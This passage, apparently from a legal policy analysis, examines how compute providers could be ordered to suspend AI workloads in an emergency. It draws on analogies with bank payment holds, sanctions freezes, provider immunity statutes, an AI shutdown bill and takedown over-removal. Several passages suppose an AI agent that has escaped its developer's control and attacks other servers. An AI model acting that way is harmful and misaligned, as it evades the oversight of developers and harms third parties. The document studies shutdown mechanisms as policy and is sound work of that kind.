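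The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* reported that the requests led to 2,048 measures against assets, including account freezes. That is about one measure for every 28 requests, which suggests that the great majority of payments went ahead. The ratio isn't a refusal rate, though, because a refusal may lead to no measure or more than one.

Decisions took 2.8 days on average, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026), while the agency received more than 200 requests per working day. A specialist unit can therefore handle a heavy caseload well within a legal deadline. A compute agency would receive far fewer requests but would have to answer them in hours, possibly at night.

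Refusals kept £382.6 million from suspects, compared with £240.1 million the previous year, a figure in the government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 outcomes progress report*. These totals don't show how many refusals were justified. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* recorded a rise in refusals in 2023–24, which the agency took as a sign that businesses were sending better requests. The rise could also mean that officials had become stricter.

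For compute, the most interesting part of the banking system is the rule that a hold ends if the agency does not reply by the deadline. This protects customers from a slow agency, because the release does not depend on a reply. A mistaken release also does limited harm in banking, since it frees only one payment or one account. If the same rule applied to a compute provider, it could restart a system that is still attacking people.

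Reversing the default would keep a harmless developer offline if a duty officer missed a call. One compromise is to let the machines restart after the deadline but keep their outside connections closed for a few more hours. A training run could then continue, while an attack would be much harder. This would not help a chatbot company, whose service depends on those connections, so a judge or a second official should be available to lift the restriction.

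Britain also exempts some small transactions, with a limit that rose to £1,000 in 2023, so that banks don't have to ask about trivial sums. A compute law could similarly let providers deal with minor abuse, such as a single hijacked server, under their ordinary contracts.

### Delaying a payment to protect the customer

In October 2024 Britain gave banks a separate power to delay payments when they suspect a fraudster has deceived the customer. A bank normally has to complete a domestic payment by the end of the next business day. It can now wait until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the instruction if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by somebody other than the customer and needs time to contact the customer or the police.

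By the end of the next business day, the bank must normally tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it, and any information it needs from them. It must also cover interest and charges that the customer incurs because of the delay. These duties discourage needless holds without exposing the bank to very large claims.

The power to delay payments came into force in the same month as a rule requiring banks to reimburse many victims of these frauds, up to £85,000 per claim, which made missing a fraud more expensive. In the earlier model of provider incentives, immunity combined with a penalty produced the most over-suspension. For banks, the reasonable-grounds test, the four-day limit and the duty to pay interest should reduce unnecessary delays.

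The payment hold is a better model for a compute provider's first response than the consent system, although its time limit would have to be hours instead of days. It requires stronger evidence, ends at a fixed time and imposes modest liability for mistakes. It also separates customers who are victims from those who are suspects. A developer that has lost control of its system is more like a fraud victim, so the provider should call it immediately. If the customer is deliberately running the attack, a warning could help it move the system, so a secrecy rule closer to the ban on tipping off makes more sense. The provider may not know which kind of customer it has, so the law would need to allow a short delay before the provider notifies the customer.

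Interest is a poor measure of a compute customer's losses, however. A training run can often resume from its last saved copy, losing only some hours of work and the rent. But a company that serves a model to hospitals may lose contracts and patients' trust, and restoring its machines would not bring them back.

### Freezing by name

Sanctions law leaves banks little discretion. When a US bank finds that a customer is on the Treasury's list of blocked persons, it must freeze the customer's property immediately and report this within 10 business days. The bank doesn't need to suspect any particular payment. The freeze also covers companies in which blocked persons together own at least 50%.

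Civil liability for breaching US sanctions is strict, so a bank that lets a prohibited payment through can owe a penalty even if it didn't know it was dealing with a blocked person. The maximum penalty in most US programs is the greater of several hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction. Britain adopted strict civil liability for sanctions breaches in 2022. A bank that freezes too much runs less risk, partly because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) protects good-faith compliance.

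Even a clear list is hard to apply. In 2019 Apple paid $466,912 to settle claims that it had hosted apps for a sanctioned Slovenian company. The list gave the name as "SIS d.o.o.", and Apple's software failed to match it with "SIS DOO" in its own records.

The opposite error harmed Sergio Ramirez. A car dealer refused to sell to him because his credit report marked him as a possible match for names on the list. TransUnion, which supplied the report, had compared only first and last names. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that 1,853 people could seek damages because TransUnion had sent similar alerts about them to businesses.

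A list of barred customers would help compute providers deal with threats that officials already know about. An agency could name customers that had used rented machines for serious attacks, and every provider would have to refuse them. A customer that lost its account at one cloud company could not simply open another elsewhere. Providers would need reliable ways to identify customers, and attackers could still use stolen accounts or new shell companies.

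The agency could also list dangerous models by a digital fingerprint of their weights. But a small change to the weights would produce a different fingerprint, and a provider would have to look inside customers' files to find a match. The list also wouldn't include an AI system that goes wrong for the first time.

Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency to hide its origin, exposed a further problem with using sanctions to block software. The Treasury sanctioned the service in 2022. Two years later the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that some of its programs weren't property that the Treasury could block, because nobody could alter them or control who used them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025. An AI agent that has escaped its developer's control might raise the same question, but the servers it uses always belong to somebody. A suspension order should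 therefore name machines and accounts as well as the agent.

Sanctions law has a system of licences worth copying, in which the government can allow a blocked person to pay for a lawyer or basic living costs while the rest of the money stays frozen. An agency could likewise let a suspended developer retrieve its data, or run one feature that a hospital needs, under supervision. Sanctions licences can take months, so a compute agency would have to prepare standard permissions in advance.

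### Why banks report too much

Strong immunity for reporting and heavy penalties for failing to report give banks a reason to report almost anything. In its brief *AER Advisors v. Fidelity Brokerage Services* (2018), SIFMA, a securities-industry group, described firms as filing reports to satisfy regulators while facing nuisance lawsuits from the people they report. SIFMA wanted courts to remove the risk of lawsuits, which would leave the pressure to file unchanged.

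In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007), the economist Előd Takáts modeled how fines affect banks' reporting of suspected money laundering. In his model, a bank knows more than the government about its customers' transactions and pays a fine if it fails to report one that proves to be money laundering. If the fine is too high, the bank reports weak suspicions along with strong ones. Investigators can't easily separate them, so more reports can give the government less information. Takáts found US data consistent with this account.

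In a simplified version, the bank reports whenever the probability of a crime exceeds c / F, where c is the cost of a report and F is the fine for missing a crime. If a report costs $100 and the fine is $1 million, the bank reports anything that is more than 0.01% likely to be criminal. Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. With the same fine, a fee that brought the total cost of a report to $10,000 would raise the threshold to 1%.

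US banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby group that wants lighter rules, surveyed 19 banks in 2018 and found that a median of 4% of their reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. That figure understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search the database without contacting the bank. But even if the true figure were several times higher, most reports would still have no visible result.

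In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators tried to reduce defensive reporting. They told banks that cash transactions near the $10,000 reporting limit don't by themselves require a suspicious activity report, and that banks needn't document every decision not to file one. A compute regulator could easily adopt a similar policy from the beginning. Providers that must justify every decision to leave a workload running will soon find it easier to stop some workloads.

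Unnecessary suspensions would probably be less common than unnecessary bank reports, because a provider loses goodwill and perhaps income each time it suspends a customer. But each one does far more harm, because it interrupts somebody's work immediately, while an unnecessary report may sit unread in a database.

### Customers whom banks no longer want

Banks can also avoid risk by closing accounts or refusing certain kinds of customer, which regulators call de-risking and critics often call debanking. UK banks closed more than 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 five years earlier, according to Financial Conduct Authority figures that newspapers published in 2023. Many of those closures may have been justified, so the increase alone doesn't show how many innocent customers lost their accounts.

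The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking found that small money-transfer firms and charities working in dangerous countries were among the most affected. It identified profitability as the main reason. Such customers bring in little revenue but need expensive checks, which a bank can avoid by dropping the customer.

Politicians have mostly responded to a different complaint, that banks drop customers for their views or their line of business. In August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling regulators to stop criticizing banks over "reputation risk" and to look for past cases of political debanking. In December, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, reported that the nine largest had restricted services to lawful industries such as oil, firearms and cryptocurrency. These restrictions are weak evidence about liability rules, since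 some of them stemmed from the banks' own public commitments.

Britain tightened the procedure for closing bank accounts. For contracts made from April 28, 2026, banks must generally give 90 days' notice, up from two months, and explain the reason specifically enough for the customer to understand it. Exceptions apply where the bank suspects serious crime.

A penalty for failing to suspend could likewise lead compute providers to refuse legitimate customers, much as takedown laws can lead online platforms to remove lawful posts. Suppose a small security-research firm brings a provider $50,000 a year in profit and has a 1% annual chance of causing an emergency that the provider would miss. If the penalty is $20 million, the expected cost is $200,000 a year, so the provider does better by refusing the firm. The provider would keep a frontier developer that brought in $30 million a year in profit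 even if the developer's risk were 100 times greater, because the expected cost would be $20 million a year.

The rule would thus lead providers to turn away small customers but barely affect the largest ones, whose systems worry legislators most. Suspension counts wouldn't reveal this, because they leave out customers who were refused an account. A regulator would also have to ask providers how many AI customers they had refused or dropped, and why. Penalizing providers only for disobeying orders would remove much of the incentive, since they could avoid the penalty by obeying and wouldn't have to guess which customers might later cause trouble.

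## Immunity for providers that obey a government order in US law

A provider that obeys a suspension order avoids the government's penalty, but its customer may still sue for breach of contract. Congress has usually addressed this problem in other fields by giving companies immunity for doing what officials tell them. The wording of the immunity varies considerably between statutes, and it largely determines who bears the loss when an order turns out to be unlawful.

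### How the existing immunities work

The immunity clause of IEEPA, the sanctions statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, contains two protections. Under the first, obeying a direction is a "full acquittance and discharge" of the obligation it affects. If the Treasury tells AWS to freeze a customer's account, AWS no longer owes that customer the computing it would have supplied during the freeze. The discharge applies only "to the extent thereof", meaning that it covers only what the direction required. It doesn't depend on good faith.

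The clause also bars liability "in any court" for anything a person does or omits "in good faith" in administering the statute or relying on it. Suppose AWS freezes the wrong account because two customers have nearly identical names. The discharge doesn't protect AWS, because it hasn't complied with the direction, but the good-faith bar probably does if the mistake was honest.

Section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects a company from "damages or penalties" for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the act. The protection holds even if a court later declares the order invalid, and it does not require the company to have acted in good faith. Federal regulations extend the same protection to compliance with an "official action" under the Commerce Department's priority rules. Section 707 is permanent, but if officials issued an order after the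 act's temporary powers had lapsed, a customer could argue that the order was not issued under the act.

Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas tested how far the Defense Production Act protects a supplier from its customers' claims. Eastern sued over the late delivery of about 90 jets during the Vietnam War, and a jury awarded it roughly $24.5 million. McDonnell Douglas blamed military work that officials had pressed it to put first, often through informal requests. In 1976 the Fifth Circuit overturned the award and accepted that informal priorities could excuse delay. The ruling could help a compute provider whose customer sues over lost machine time, but a provider would be unwise to treat every phone call from an official as an order.

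Lawyers disagree about whether section 707 also covers injuries caused by a company's products. *Defending the Producers*, an article that takes the manufacturers' side, argues that it should, "contrary to some interpretations". The phrase "damages or penalties" also leaves a gap because it omits injunctions. A suspended developer could ask a judge to order the provider to restore service, which might be worth more than damages to a developer in the middle of a training run.

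The Stored Communications Act of 1986 protects communications companies that give customers' data to investigators. It bars lawsuits over "information, facilities, or assistance" that a company provides in accordance with the terms of a warrant, subpoena or similar document. Good-faith reliance on such a document is also a complete defense under any law. In *Sams v. Yahoo!* (2013), a customer argued that Yahoo, a California company, should have ignored subpoenas from Georgia because they had no force outside that state. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Yahoo because the subpoenas looked valid and nothing about them should have alerted the company to a problem.

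In 2008 Congress created a different procedure for companies that assist intelligence agencies. A court must promptly dismiss a lawsuit over that assistance if the Attorney General certifies that one of five grounds applies. Three grounds cover help given under a court order, a written certification or a directive. Another covers companies that gave no help, and the last concerns a surveillance program that had already ended. The judge must accept the certification unless it lacks "substantial evidence," a fairly low standard. If disclosure would harm national security, the judge reviews the evidence in private and can't publicly reveal which ground applied. Only the Attorney General, an acting Attorney General or the deputy may certify.

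The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 grants immunity that doesn't depend on obeying an order, so it is closer to a safe harbor. Once the health secretary declares an emergency and lists the vaccines, drugs or devices involved, people who make, distribute or administer them are immune from claims over their use. The act's definition of loss expressly includes business interruption, the main loss that a suspended AI developer would suffer. The only exception allows a federal lawsuit for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, so a company that loses only money can't use it, even if somebody harmed the company deliberately.

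| Law | Acts covered | State of mind required | Bars state-law claims? | What the injured party can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Obeying a direction, or acting in reliance on the statute | None for the discharge; good faith for the wider bar | Yes | Challenge the order in a suit against the government |
| Defense Production Act, section 707 | Anything that results directly or indirectly from obeying | None | Yes for damages, though product claims are disputed | Seek an injunction, or claim against the government |
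| Stored Communications Act | Giving data or assistance under legal process | Good faith for the complete defense | Yes | Sue the United States over a willful violation |
| 2008 surveillance immunity | Assisting an intelligence agency | None; the Attorney General certifies the facts | Yes, and it also bars state investigations | Sue the government |
| PREP Act | Making, supplying or using listed medical products | Anything short of willful misconduct | Yes | Claim from a federal fund for serious injury, or sue over willful misconduct |

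None of these laws fits a domestic AI emergency. IEEPA comes closest because it can already support an order to freeze a foreign customer's computing. Section 707 has the most useful wording for compute because a provider wouldn't have to prove what it believed.

### Hercules and the cost of a good defense

Immunity doesn't guarantee that a company will recover its losses. During the Vietnam War, Hercules and other chemical companies made the herbicide Agent Orange for the US military under contracts backed by the Defense Production Act. Veterans later sued them over illnesses they attributed to it. The manufacturers settled in 1984 for $180 million. Hercules paid nearly $19 million of that, and a smaller firm, Wm. T. Thompson, paid about $3 million. Both then asked the government to reimburse them.

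In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled six to two that the government did not have to cover the companies' losses. The companies had cited section 707 as evidence that the government had agreed to do so. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the section provides "immunity, not indemnity". It may defeat a lawsuit, but it doesn't require the government to pay a company that settles or loses one.

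A compute provider could easily end up in the same position. If a developer sues for $200 million and the provider thinks it has a 95% chance of winning on immunity, its expected loss is $10 million before legal fees. It might well settle for $8 million, and under *Hercules* it couldn't recover that money from the government merely because a statute had given it a defense. A clause that requires courts to dismiss such claims early therefore protects the provider better than the same immunity raised at trial. The 2008 law has such a clause and allows an immediate appeal if the judge refuses to dismiss.

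### The telephone companies

The longest fight over this kind of immunity began in January 2006, when AT&T customers sued the company, alleging that it had let the National Security Agency search their communications without warrants. In *Hepting v. AT&T*, Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case, writing that no reasonable company in AT&T's position could have believed the alleged dragnet was legal. Customers brought dozens of similar lawsuits against telephone companies.

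Congress ended those lawsuits with the certification procedure. One of its five grounds covered only assistance with a surveillance program that the President had authorized between September 11, 2001, and January 17, 2007. To qualify, the company had to have received a written request or directive indicating that the President had authorized the activity and that it had been determined to be lawful. The determination didn't have to be correct. Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed his certification in September 2008, Walker dismissed the cases in 2009, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the law in 2011.

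On the same day, the Ninth Circuit allowed a separate lawsuit, *Jewel v. NSA*, to continue against the government, so customers still had a case after losing their claims against the providers. They won nothing from it, because a judge ruled against them in 2019, partly on the ground that a trial would expose state secrets. A suspended developer would have an easier time, since it would at least know that someone had stopped its machines. But the evidence behind the order might be classified, and a statute that leaves the developer to sue the government should give it some way to contest that evidence.

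The surveillance cases are also the best argument against generous immunity. Qwest, another telephone company, reportedly declined to take part because the government had no court order. The companies that cooperated ended up no worse off than Qwest, and some later companies have probably noticed this. Fear of liability gives a company a reason to ask whether an order is lawful, which sometimes nobody else is in a position to do.

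That objection is weaker for emergency suspensions than for surveillance. A secret search may go undiscovered for years, while a suspended customer usually knows within minutes and can go to court. Delay is also more dangerous when an AI system is attacking people. It seems better to let the provider obey and have a judge review the order afterwards, as long as there are limits on whose orders the provider may obey.

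### Unlawful orders and excessive compliance

Suppose DHS orders a provider to stop a developer's machines for a day, and the provider's lawyers doubt that the order is lawful. If the provider obeys and a court later voids the order, assume that it owes the developer $30 million. If it refuses and the order proves valid, it pays a $20 million fine. Let v be the chance that the order is invalid. Obeying is cheaper when

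v × 30 < (1 − v) × 20

which holds when v is below 40%. With doubts stronger than that, a provider looking only at its own costs would refuse, even if the evidence of an attack was overwhelming and the only defect was that the wrong official had signed. A rule like section 707 removes the $30 million, so the provider obeys whatever v is.

IEEPA is less clear about invalid orders. Its protections apply to directions "issued under" the statute, and companies have had more reason to question what the statute authorizes since the Supreme Court's tariff ruling in February 2026. If the President used IEEPA to halt a purely domestic workload and a court held that he had exceeded his powers, the developer could argue that the direction was never issued under the statute. The provider would reply that the good-faith bar is meant for this situation. The provider would probably win, but Congress could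 have prevented the dispute by including section 707's sentence on invalid orders in IEEPA.

Courts are less willing to grant immunity when a company goes beyond its instructions. The Navy hired the Campbell-Ewald Company to text recruiting messages to people who had agreed to receive them, but messages also went to people who hadn't. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a contractor has no immunity when it breaks both the law and the government's explicit instructions. The company had sought an immunity that dates back to *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction* (1940), in which a contractor's work on the Missouri River had washed away private land. That contractor escaped liability because it had done what Congress validly authorized, and the landowner could seek payment from the government. It is uncertain whether *Yearsley* helps a company that obeys a regulator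 but has no government contract.

A provider can exceed a suspension order in several ways, which deserve different treatment. A colocation operator told to stop one tenant's machines may have to cut power to a whole row, including other tenants' machines. If the equipment can't cut power more selectively, immunity should cover the other tenants' losses, because the operator couldn't obey without causing them. A cloud company might also suspend a second account because it uses the same stolen credentials. That may be sensible, but it is the provider's own decision, so it belongs under whatever safe harbor covers suspensions without an order. A provider that leaves a customer offline for three days after a six-hour order ends, because restoring service is inconvenient, shouldn't have immunity for the extra time.

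Section 707's phrase "directly or indirectly" would clearly help the colocation operator. It might also help the provider that was slow to restore service, which is a good reason not to copy the phrase unchanged.

### A clause for compute suspension

A short clause could combine the better parts of these statutes:

> No person is liable in any court, under federal law, state law or a contract, for an act or omission reasonably necessary to carry out a suspension order that appears valid, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Anyone injured by an invalid order may bring a claim against the United States.

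"No person" matters because it covers everyone who carries out the order, and the order may name only one of the companies that have to do so. It also avoids a list of protected companies, which would go out of date. The 2008 law listed several kinds of communications company. After the surveillance court ruled that a company, reportedly a data-center operator, fell outside that definition, Congress expanded it in 2024 to include any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions such as hotels and restaurants. The words "reasonably necessary" keep the immunity from extending too far.

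The covered acts should include cutting network links, preserving a copy of the model for investigators, and refusing to restart the machines until the order ends. The phrase "reasonably necessary" would let judges deny protection to a provider that carelessly erases a customer's data during a suspension. Because judges would decide this in hindsight, providers would still face some uncertainty. An agency could reduce it by specifying the required measures in each order.

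An order "appears valid" if it passes the authentication checks that the agency and the provider agreed in advance. A provider that knows the order is forged or has been withdrawn shouldn't be protected just because it appears valid. Telephone orders are harder to handle because an official may need a workload stopped before anyone can prepare a document. The clause could protect compliance with an authenticated oral order for a short period, such as two hours, and end the protection if no written order follows. Without such a limit, officials could use informal pressure to stop companies they dislike without leaving a record.

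The mention of contracts matters because, if a statute overrode only "state law", a court could still allow claims that a provider broke a promise not to suspend service. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), members of a frequent-flyer program sued when the airline changed the rules for miles they had already earned. Federal law barred states from regulating airline prices and services, but the Supreme Court let the contract claims proceed because the airline had made the promises itself.

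The 2008 law bars states from investigating a company's assistance at all, a rule that protected secret programs. Congress need not go that far for suspension orders. If a suspension takes a hospital's software offline, a state health regulator has good reason to ask the provider what happened, and answering questions is a small burden compared with paying damages.

The claim against the United States replaces the claim that the customer loses against the provider. Without it, the customer would bear the whole loss from an official's mistake unless an existing remedy applied. It also gives officials a reason to be careful, although taxpayers would pay the compensation and it would not come out of the responsible department's budget.

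### A company that obeys an order under H.R. 9917

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) has no clause giving immunity to providers that obey a shutdown order. The bill mentions good-faith efforts to comply only as a factor DHS would consider when setting a penalty. A company that obeyed an order would have to defend itself with existing law. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act wouldn't help, since it covers only orders under that act.

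Existing law already offers some protection. A valid federal order overrides state law that conflicts with it, so a customer couldn't win damages merely because a developer had done what DHS lawfully required. Many contracts excuse a company that obeys the government. Courts also generally excuse a party when a government order makes performance impracticable, unless the contract assigns that party the risk. For sales of goods, the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, excuses a seller who complies in good faith with a government order, even if the order later proves invalid. Computing is usually a service, so a provider could cite that rule only by analogy.

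The risk of liability is greatest when a court sets the order aside. Suppose DHS orders a developer to shut down a model after an incident, and a court later finds that the incident fell within the bill's exclusion for structured testing. Hospitals and software companies that had built products on the model might then sue the developer, which couldn't rely on the order's validity as a defense.

A vague order could also lead to disputes. The bill lets DHS order "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of an incident without requiring it to specify the action. If an order only repeated that phrase, the developer would have to choose between throttling and a complete shutdown. If it chose a shutdown, a customer could claim that throttling would have been enough and that the shutdown was the developer's choice. DHS could prevent most of these disputes by stating what the developer must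 do and when the action must end.

A cloud company would be in an even weaker position, because DHS would address the order to the developer. If OpenAI received an order and asked CoreWeave to switch off the machines, OpenAI could hardly complain afterwards. But another customer using the same machines might sue CoreWeave, and CoreWeave would have no order of its own to cite in its defense.

The bill already requires the company to confirm that it has carried out the order, and DHS to verify this through an audit or inspection. Congress could build on this by letting the company file the order and the verification in court to obtain an early dismissal. That would work like the Attorney General's certification, but the company's protection wouldn't depend on whether a later administration was willing to defend the order.

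### The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

A provider that acts before receiving an order might seek protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which many technology companies already rely on. In early December 2026, the act was in force but due to expire on December 11.

Congress let CISA 2015 expire on September 30, 2025, and revived it on November 12, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). It lapsed again for several days after January 30. President Trump signed a further extension on February 3, which was retroactive to the original expiry, according to Brown's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). The current extension is part of a stopgap funding law that Trump signed on September 2, and Congress had not agreed on a replacement by December 1 (IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces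 Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*). Another stopgap appeared "inevitable", according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, is blocking a long renewal unless it also restricts government pressure on social media companies, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

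The act covers sharing information about cyber threats, monitoring networks, and operating "defensive measures" against attacks. A provider that noticed an AI agent breaking into someone else's servers could probably tell CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and warn other providers with little risk of a lawsuit. Brown noted that the act also has an antitrust exemption and overrides state law. The exemption would be useful if competing cloud companies had to compare evidence about one customer.

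The act protects a provider well when it raises an alarm but poorly when it suspends the customer. Its express bar on lawsuits covers monitoring and sharing information. The act also authorizes defensive measures, but it doesn't extend that express bar to them, and its definition excludes measures that substantially harm other people's systems without their consent. A provider could argue that switching off servers it owns and rents out is a defensive measure on its own system. The customer would answer that the act expressly leaves contracts intact, and that answer would be hard to overcome under a contract as restrictive as OpenAI's with CoreWeave.

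The lapses don't seem to have done much damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat data, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new participants. Companies can wait a week to share a report or hope that Congress will renew their protection retroactively. A provider deciding whether to stop a customer's machines in an emergency can't do either, so Congress should avoid tying a suspension immunity to the next funding deadline.

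## Over-removal under takedown laws and the risk of over-suspension

Website hosts have much more experience acting on unproven complaints than compute providers do. Under the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a host that receives a copyright complaint can remove the material or risk a lawsuit. Studies of how hosts respond help show whether a suspension law would lead compute providers to halt harmless workloads.

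### How a copyright takedown works

Section 512 of the DMCA shields hosts from paying damages for their users' infringement if they follow a procedure set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*. If a record company objects to the music in a user's video, it sends the host a signed notice that identifies the song and the video and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized. The company must declare under penalty of perjury that it is authorized to act for the copyright owner, but not that the video infringes.

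The host then removes the video "expeditiously", a word the statute doesn't define, and tells the user. The user can send a counter-notice, which must include their name and address, their consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court, and a statement under penalty of perjury that they believe in good faith that the removal was a mistake.

The host forwards the counter-notice to the record company and restores the video 10 to 14 business days after receiving it, unless the company sues first. If a counter-notice arrived on Monday, March 2, 2026, the video would return between March 16 and March 20.

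The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains that responding to a takedown notice is always voluntary, but a host that ignores a valid one loses its statutory protection, and a court may hold it liable for infringement. A host that removes material in good faith "shall not be liable to any person" for the removal, even if the material proves lawful. When the host acts on a notice against a user's files, it keeps this immunity only if it tells the user and honors any counter-notice.

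### Why hosts remove first

A host that loses a copyright case can owe between $750 and $30,000 per work, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Removing lawful material costs it very little. Suppose a wrongful removal costs the host $10 in goodwill, and leaving up an infringing file costs it $1,000 on average, after allowing for the small chance of a lawsuit. By the threshold formula for suspensions, the host loses least by removing any file that is more than about 1% likely to infringe. It has no reason to pay a lawyer $50 to check a file, because the check would save it at most $10.

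Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and notice senders for *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. Most services said they removed material when they were unsure, and four reported removing everything they were asked to. One described it as "betting the company" to leave material up after judging a notice false. Services with loyal users and a manageable number of notices were more willing to challenge notices. Some asked senders to withdraw doubtful complaints.

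The legal risk of leaving material up fell in March 2026, when the Supreme Court held in *Cox v. Sony* that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowing about the infringement isn't enough (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that the rule would "eviscerate" the safe harbor (Haug Partners, *Internet Service Providers Need Not Face the Music for Consumer Piracy*). Lawyers at Perkins Coie expected most providers to keep following the procedure for extra protection (*Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*). If hosts now start rejecting weak notices, that would be good evidence that fear of liability caused many of the earlier removals.

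### Baseless complaints

In 2003, Oxford researchers posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which is long out of copyright, on one website in Britain and one in the United States (EDRi, *Study*, 2004). They then complained to the hosting providers on behalf of an invented Mill foundation. The British provider removed the page within 24 hours (Nas, *The Multatuli Project*, 2004). The American provider first asked for a declaration of good faith, and the researchers did not pursue the complaint.

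Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, ran a larger test in 2004 with ten providers. It posted an 1871 text by the Dutch writer Multatuli, labeled it public domain, and complained from a Hotmail address in the name of an invented literary society. Seven providers removed the text, one of them within three hours. Another of the seven sent the fake complainant the customer's private contact details and year of birth.

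Only one provider showed any sign of having read the page. Another refused because it distrusted the Hotmail address, and a third apparently never dealt with the complaint. Two of the seven had asked the complainant to fill in a questionnaire, and neither noticed that the group had given a false address and the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall.

Three of the ten Dutch providers tested were hosting companies for business customers, and all three removed the text, according to EDRi's *7 of 10 NL providers remove public domain text* (2004). These three are the closest match in the test to compute providers, but three companies tested more than 20 years ago are weak evidence. The test also exaggerated the problem, because the invented customer never answered the providers' warnings, and a real customer's reply would probably have prevented some of the removals.

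### How many real complaints are bad?

To find out how often genuine takedown requests are flawed, Urban and colleagues randomly sampled 1,826 of the more than 108 million requests in a public archive. Nearly all had gone to Google's web search between May and October 2013. They compared each request with the page it targeted and found 28.4% questionable. In about one in 25 requests, the page plainly didn't match the work. For example, a request about a song by the singer Usher targeted a film called *House of Usher*. Other requests failed to identify the work properly or raised a question of fair use, the rule that allows some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism.

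Google reported removing 97.5% of the links that people complained about. If that rate held for this sample, at least 26% of the requests were questionable but led to removal. Many of those removals may have been correct, because a request can describe a pirated copy badly and still be right that it infringes.

*Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, by a critic at Nova Southeastern University, objected that the sample consisted almost entirely of notices to Google, so the 28% figure can't describe takedowns in general. The objection is correct, and Urban and colleagues gave the same warning. Google helped fund the research, though the researchers said it had no influence on the results. The figure could also be too low, because the researchers usually gave the sender the benefit of the doubt when they could no longer see the material, which happened in 26% of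 cases.

The share of questionable requests was much higher, about 70%, in a separate sample of requests to Google's image search. One person had sent more than half of the requests in that sample, all of them probably invalid. Without that person's requests, the share was 37%.

An Israeli study listed by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) found a similar pattern in takedown requests against 9,890 web addresses. Two-thirds of the requests had nothing to do with copyright, and one abusive sender made most of those. Among the real copyright requests, at least 88% targeted clear infringement and only 5% targeted material that was probably lawful. A few abusive senders can therefore cause much of the problem, which makes it easier to control.

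Joe Karaganis told TorrentFreak that automated systems made fewer mistakes than people on average, but produced too many takedown notices for anyone to review properly (*28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*). Compute providers could face the same problem if victims' security software starts sending alarms automatically.

### Users rarely object

Users rarely send the counter-notices that could reverse mistaken removals and reduce the resulting harm. Only one of the companies and rightsholders that Urban and colleagues consulted received more than a handful a year. One rightsholder had sent Google nearly 9,000 notices in two years and received seven counter-notices. Two concerned the rightsholder's own clerical errors, and five came from Russian or Ukrainian piracy sites. Hosts said that ordinary users found takedown notices frightening and didn't want to face a media company's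 lawyers.

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society also lists a survey by Jon Penney in which only 34% of 1,296 people said they would challenge a mistaken takedown. In a French government survey, 58% of users whose uploads had been blocked had challenged the most recent block, and 56% of those challenges succeeded. Platforms' own appeal forms usually require less than a DMCA counter-notice, which may explain much of the difference. Because many users don't challenge removals, a low number of objections doesn't show that a host made few mistakes.

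### Germany and the European Union

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) put more direct pressure on platforms. From January 2018, large social networks had to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within a week, or risk fines of up to €50 million. Techdirt's *Lessons From Making Internet Companies Liable For User's Speech* (2018) reported that Daphne Keller, a platform liability specialist, predicted such laws would make over-removal increasingly common.

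The platforms' early reports didn't show indiscriminate removal. In the first half of 2018, Facebook removed 21% of the posts reported under NetzDG, YouTube 27% and Twitter 11%. William Echikson and Olivia Knodt, writing for the Brussels think tank CEPS that year, concluded that the law had not made platforms remove posts before checking them. One likely reason is that the fines applied to systematic failures in handling complaints, so a platform didn't risk €50 million each time it left up a doubtful post.

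A platform with a low removal rate can still make many mistakes. If only 10% of the reported posts were illegal, a platform that removed 21% would have been wrong in more than half of its removals. Facebook's figures were also incomplete, and German authorities fined it €2 million in 2019 for leaving complaints out of its report.

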